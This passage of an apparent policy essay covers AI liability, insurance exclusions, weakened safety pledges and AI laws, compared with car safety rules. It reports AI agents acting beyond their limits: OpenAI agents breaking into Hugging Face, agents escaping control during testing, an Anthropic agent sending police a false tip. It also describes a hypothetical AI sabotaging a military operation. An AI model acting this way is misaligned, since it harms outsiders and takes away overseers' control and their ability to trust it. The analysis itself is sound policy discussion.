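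*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of these clauses. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and wrongs such as libel when they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes only the cover for libel and similar wrongs, and a third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or finished work. More insurers have been asking state regulators for permission to use them. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the head of the insurance broker Marsh wants a more nuanced approach and warns of "real confusion and uncertainty".

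Insurers worry that one fault could cause thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays $10 million a year on average and hardly ever more than $20 million. If the companies all use the same model and the claims would all come from a single shared fault, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, which could bankrupt it.

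An exclusion could make a business more careful. If the boiler firm's policy excludes AI and its assistant gives a customer dangerous advice that leads to an injury, the firm must pay for the injury out of its own money, so the owner has more reason to want a cautious assistant. But the customer may get nothing if the firm can't afford to pay. The owner may also not know about the exclusion. The law firm Fenwick says insurers' changes aren't always clear to policyholders.

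Some start-ups now insure companies against harm caused by their AI. Fortune (2025) describes one, AIUC, which also sets a standard for AI agents and arranges audits that try to make the agents leak data or act dangerously. Safer systems cost less to insure. S&P Global describes another, Testudo, which covers harm from generative AI. This is close to what insurers did for cars, but nobody seems to have published how large the discounts are or whether they change which model a company buys.

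*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products. It finds that some insurers cover a model whose performance deteriorates, while others cover false statements, copyright disputes or deepfakes. It also notes that standard insurance deals badly with deliberate harm. Insurers are therefore more likely to give discounts for an assistant that makes few mistakes than for one that stops a salesman from lying.

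Ordinary insurers probably can't cover the worst disasters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests alternatives such as government backing and a mutual insurer owned by the developers. A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers compulsory insurance for the most advanced AI and favors a narrow, deep requirement over a broad, shallow one. That presumably means a lot of cover for a few severe risks.

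### Making developers pay

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its AI agents' break-in in July at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta is making an argument about an externality when he says that other people shouldn't have to pay to defend themselves against OpenAI's experiments.

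California is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

The suit is about protecting outsiders, but no customer asked for the attack, so an AI that was better at refusing its users' requests wouldn't have prevented it. Buyers also can't see how a developer tests its models, so they could hardly have rewarded OpenAI for testing more carefully. The wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google, which the Future of Life Institute mentions, concern what chatbots say to people, but the people who died were users.

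*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) describes growing support for a tougher rule, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, as the owner of a tiger does in many places. A developer that had to pay for every lie its users sent would have a strong reason to refuse the boiler salesman. It would also have a reason to refuse the novelist, because the developer gains very little from one more letter.

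Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open models, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Open models could suffer because a developer can't control what people do with a model after releasing its files. A developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the customers' work itself.

### Pledges without a number in them

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI developers promised to write safety frameworks explaining how they will manage severe risks. Each company wrote its own framework and can rewrite it, whereas the agreements on cars had targets that anyone could check, such as automatic braking on 95% of vehicles.

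The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

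Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the institute notes that these offers depend on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. The man in the table behaves the same way, but a pause would cost a developer vastly more than $50 a car, so the retreat is poor evidence about whether rivals could agree on something cheap.

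A pledge modelled on the braking agreement might commit each developer to refuse 95% of an agreed set of requests for help with fraud and to answer 95% of similar but innocent ones. An outside tester would publish every company's figures each year. Nearly the whole market would have to sign, as it did for the car agreements, and the market now includes Chinese developers of open-weight models. The three companies that failed the index are from the United States, China and Europe, so no single government could bring all three into negotiations.

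### What the laws cover

The European Union has the broadest AI law, the AI Act. California and New York have narrower ones that apply to developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Main requirement | Does it protect outsiders from users? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Nobody may sell or use AI for certain purposes, such as building face databases from photos scraped off the internet | Yes |
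| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Testing, record-keeping and human oversight for AI in areas such as hiring and credit | Yes, for people such as job applicants |
| EU AI Act: the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks | Partly: it covers misuse, but also AI that escapes control |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | Only from catastrophes |
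| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Only from catastrophes |

Developers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter focuses on four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The first two mostly involve users hurting outsiders, and developers can reduce them partly by having their models refuse requests. Loss of control is closer to what happened at Hugging Face.

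California's law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The boiler letter falls far below that threshold. The law also doesn't list anything that a model must refuse to do. It requires developers to disclose their own plans and follow them, so it is more like requiring carmakers to publish their crash results than requiring them to make bonnets soft.

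The EU's rules on banned practices and high-risk uses do more about everyday harm to outsiders. They work partly by regulating the company that uses the AI, much as a speed limit applies to the driver whether or not the car has a limiter. This is practical when one employer screens thousands of applicants and keeps records, but checking every letter a salesman sends would be much harder.

The laws seem to have had some effect on developers. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Four carmakers also rushed to meet their deadline for automatic braking. But they had a numerical target, whereas the new frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds and properly independent audits.

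The US federal government has required very little of AI companies. In October 2026 the White House ordered the leading ones to disclose any known incidents of AI acting out of control. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to mandating anything from them.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

The police usually know which model of car hit a pedestrian, so Pastor could compare thousands of German crashes with the cars' scores. But a misleading letter doesn't show which AI wrote it, or whether any AI did. Even when everyone knows which AI was involved, the business using it is likely to blame the developer, and the developer to blame the way the business set it up, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Sometimes even the developer doesn't know what its AI did. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's research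 agents sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Anthropic apparently discovered this only later, while reviewing old logs.

Counts of AI incidents are correspondingly rough. Editors of the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, or about 30 a month, according to Stanford HAI. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, counted 435 in January 2026 alone by automatically scanning the news. Neither count includes how much people used each model, so nobody can calculate the equivalent of deaths per million registered trucks. This is a bigger problem for insurance and liability, which depend on tracing harm, than for ratings and mandates, which can rely on testing the product.

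AI models also change much faster than cars. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and published its grades in July. By November, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, which the reviewers had never seen. Testers would have to repeat their work with every major release. But speed can also help outsiders. A safety feature can take decades to reach most cars on the road, while a developer can add a safeguard to a model on its own servers, or remove one, and the change can reach every user the same day.

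Open-weight models differ from cars because one altered model can spread to anyone who downloads it, whereas in 1974 somebody had to unplug the interlock in each car separately. A mandate could make the original developer include safeguards, but it couldn't recall the altered copies. The opening speaker at a workshop of AI safety researchers said that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model", because people who want to misuse AI will look for that model (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025)).

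Refusals can still help prevent harms that require a very capable model, such as an attack on a hospital's computers. If the best closed models refuse to help and open-weight models take several months to catch up, the hospital has that time to fix its software.

People also agree much more about injuries than about wrongs. Nobody disputes that a fractured skull is bad for a pedestrian, so testers can set a limit on how hard a bonnet may hit a dummy's head. But people disagree about whether a tobacco company's business plan wrongs anybody, and whether a government wrongs its citizens through legal surveillance. MacAskill and Davidson imagine an AI that manages logistics and notices a suspicious pattern of orders for DNA samples and laboratory equipment. If it tells the authorities, it might stop a bioweapon or get an innocent biologist into trouble. They say the choice matters a great deal,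 but they don't claim to know which behaviour is right.

### Whose values, and whose market?

This disagreement is a good reason to be wary of mandates. A law that makes AI protect outsiders has to define who counts as an outsider and what counts as harming them, and the people in power will write those definitions. A government could make AI refuse to help organise a protest and call that protecting the public. Without a mandate, users who dislike one developer's values can at least switch to another.

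Lawmakers could limit this danger by covering only harms that are already illegal and that almost everyone condemns, such as fraud and biological weapons. Leaving the matter to the market also favors one group's values, because it gives much more weight to the people who pay for AI than to the people it affects.

MacAskill and Davidson suggest settling the harder cases in advance through "compromise alignment", which means finding behaviour that a broad coalition of powerful groups can accept. In one version of a scenario they describe, an AI sabotages a military operation it considers unjust, and the government replaces it with an obedient rival. In the other version, the AI follows public rules that both political parties helped to write, and it assists with the operation. Clear rules like these might have prevented some of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But a compromise among the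 powerful could easily leave out the people a government wants to watch.

Mandates could also strengthen the largest companies. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that making every model follow the same refusal policy could concentrate the market in the hands of proprietary developers, because open models would lose their advantage on risky requests. Losing some of that competition would do little harm, because it consists of helping people hurt others, but much of it serves novelists, security researchers and people who want ruder jokes.

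Exempting small developers, as California's law largely does, would protect competition, but malicious users would know which developers to turn to. Whether the exemption is worth it depends on the harm. The law should probably cover any model capable enough to help with a biological weapon, even if that reduces competition somewhat. For the boiler letter, a mandate without exemptions would burden every small developer and still miss the altered models that people have already downloaded. Enforcing the existing law against salesmen who lie would probably protect more customers.
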